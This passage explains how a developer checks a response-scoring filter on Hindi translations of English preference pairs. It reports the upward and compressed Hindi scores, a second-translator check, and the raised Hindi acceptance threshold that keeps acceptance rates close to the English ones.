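A professional translated the prompts and both responses of 400 English pairs into Hindi, and bilingual readers checked the translations. The tester removed 8 pairs with translation errors and set aside 12 in which the right answer depends on the user's country, because the designers want different scores for those. A second translator also translated 100 of the remaining 380 pairs. The score differences between the two Hindi versions had a standard deviation of 1.1, compared with 2.4 for the shifts from English to Hindi, so wording alone does not explain the variation in the shifts.

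| Responses | English average | Hindi average | Paired shift (95% interval) | Accepted, English | Accepted, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | 84% | 91% |
| Rejected | −4.0 | −1.8 | +2.2 (2.0 to 2.4) | 16% | 30% |

Accuracy was 92% in English and 91% in Hindi, with new errors on 4% of pairs and corrections on 3%.

Chosen and rejected responses both score higher in Hindi, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4, so the Hindi scores are both shifted upward and compressed. The midpoint between the two groups is 1.4 in Hindi and 0 in English, so the developer raises the Hindi threshold to 1.4. If the scores are roughly normal, the filter will then accept 83% of the chosen Hindi responses and 17% of the rejected ones, nearly the same as in English. Rescaling the Hindi scores as well would add nothing at this threshold, but it would help if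 the developer later moved the threshold.

A tester who had scored only the rejected responses would have found a shift of 2.2 points and set the threshold accordingly. The filter would then have accepted only 76% of the good Hindi answers, compared with 84% of the good English ones.
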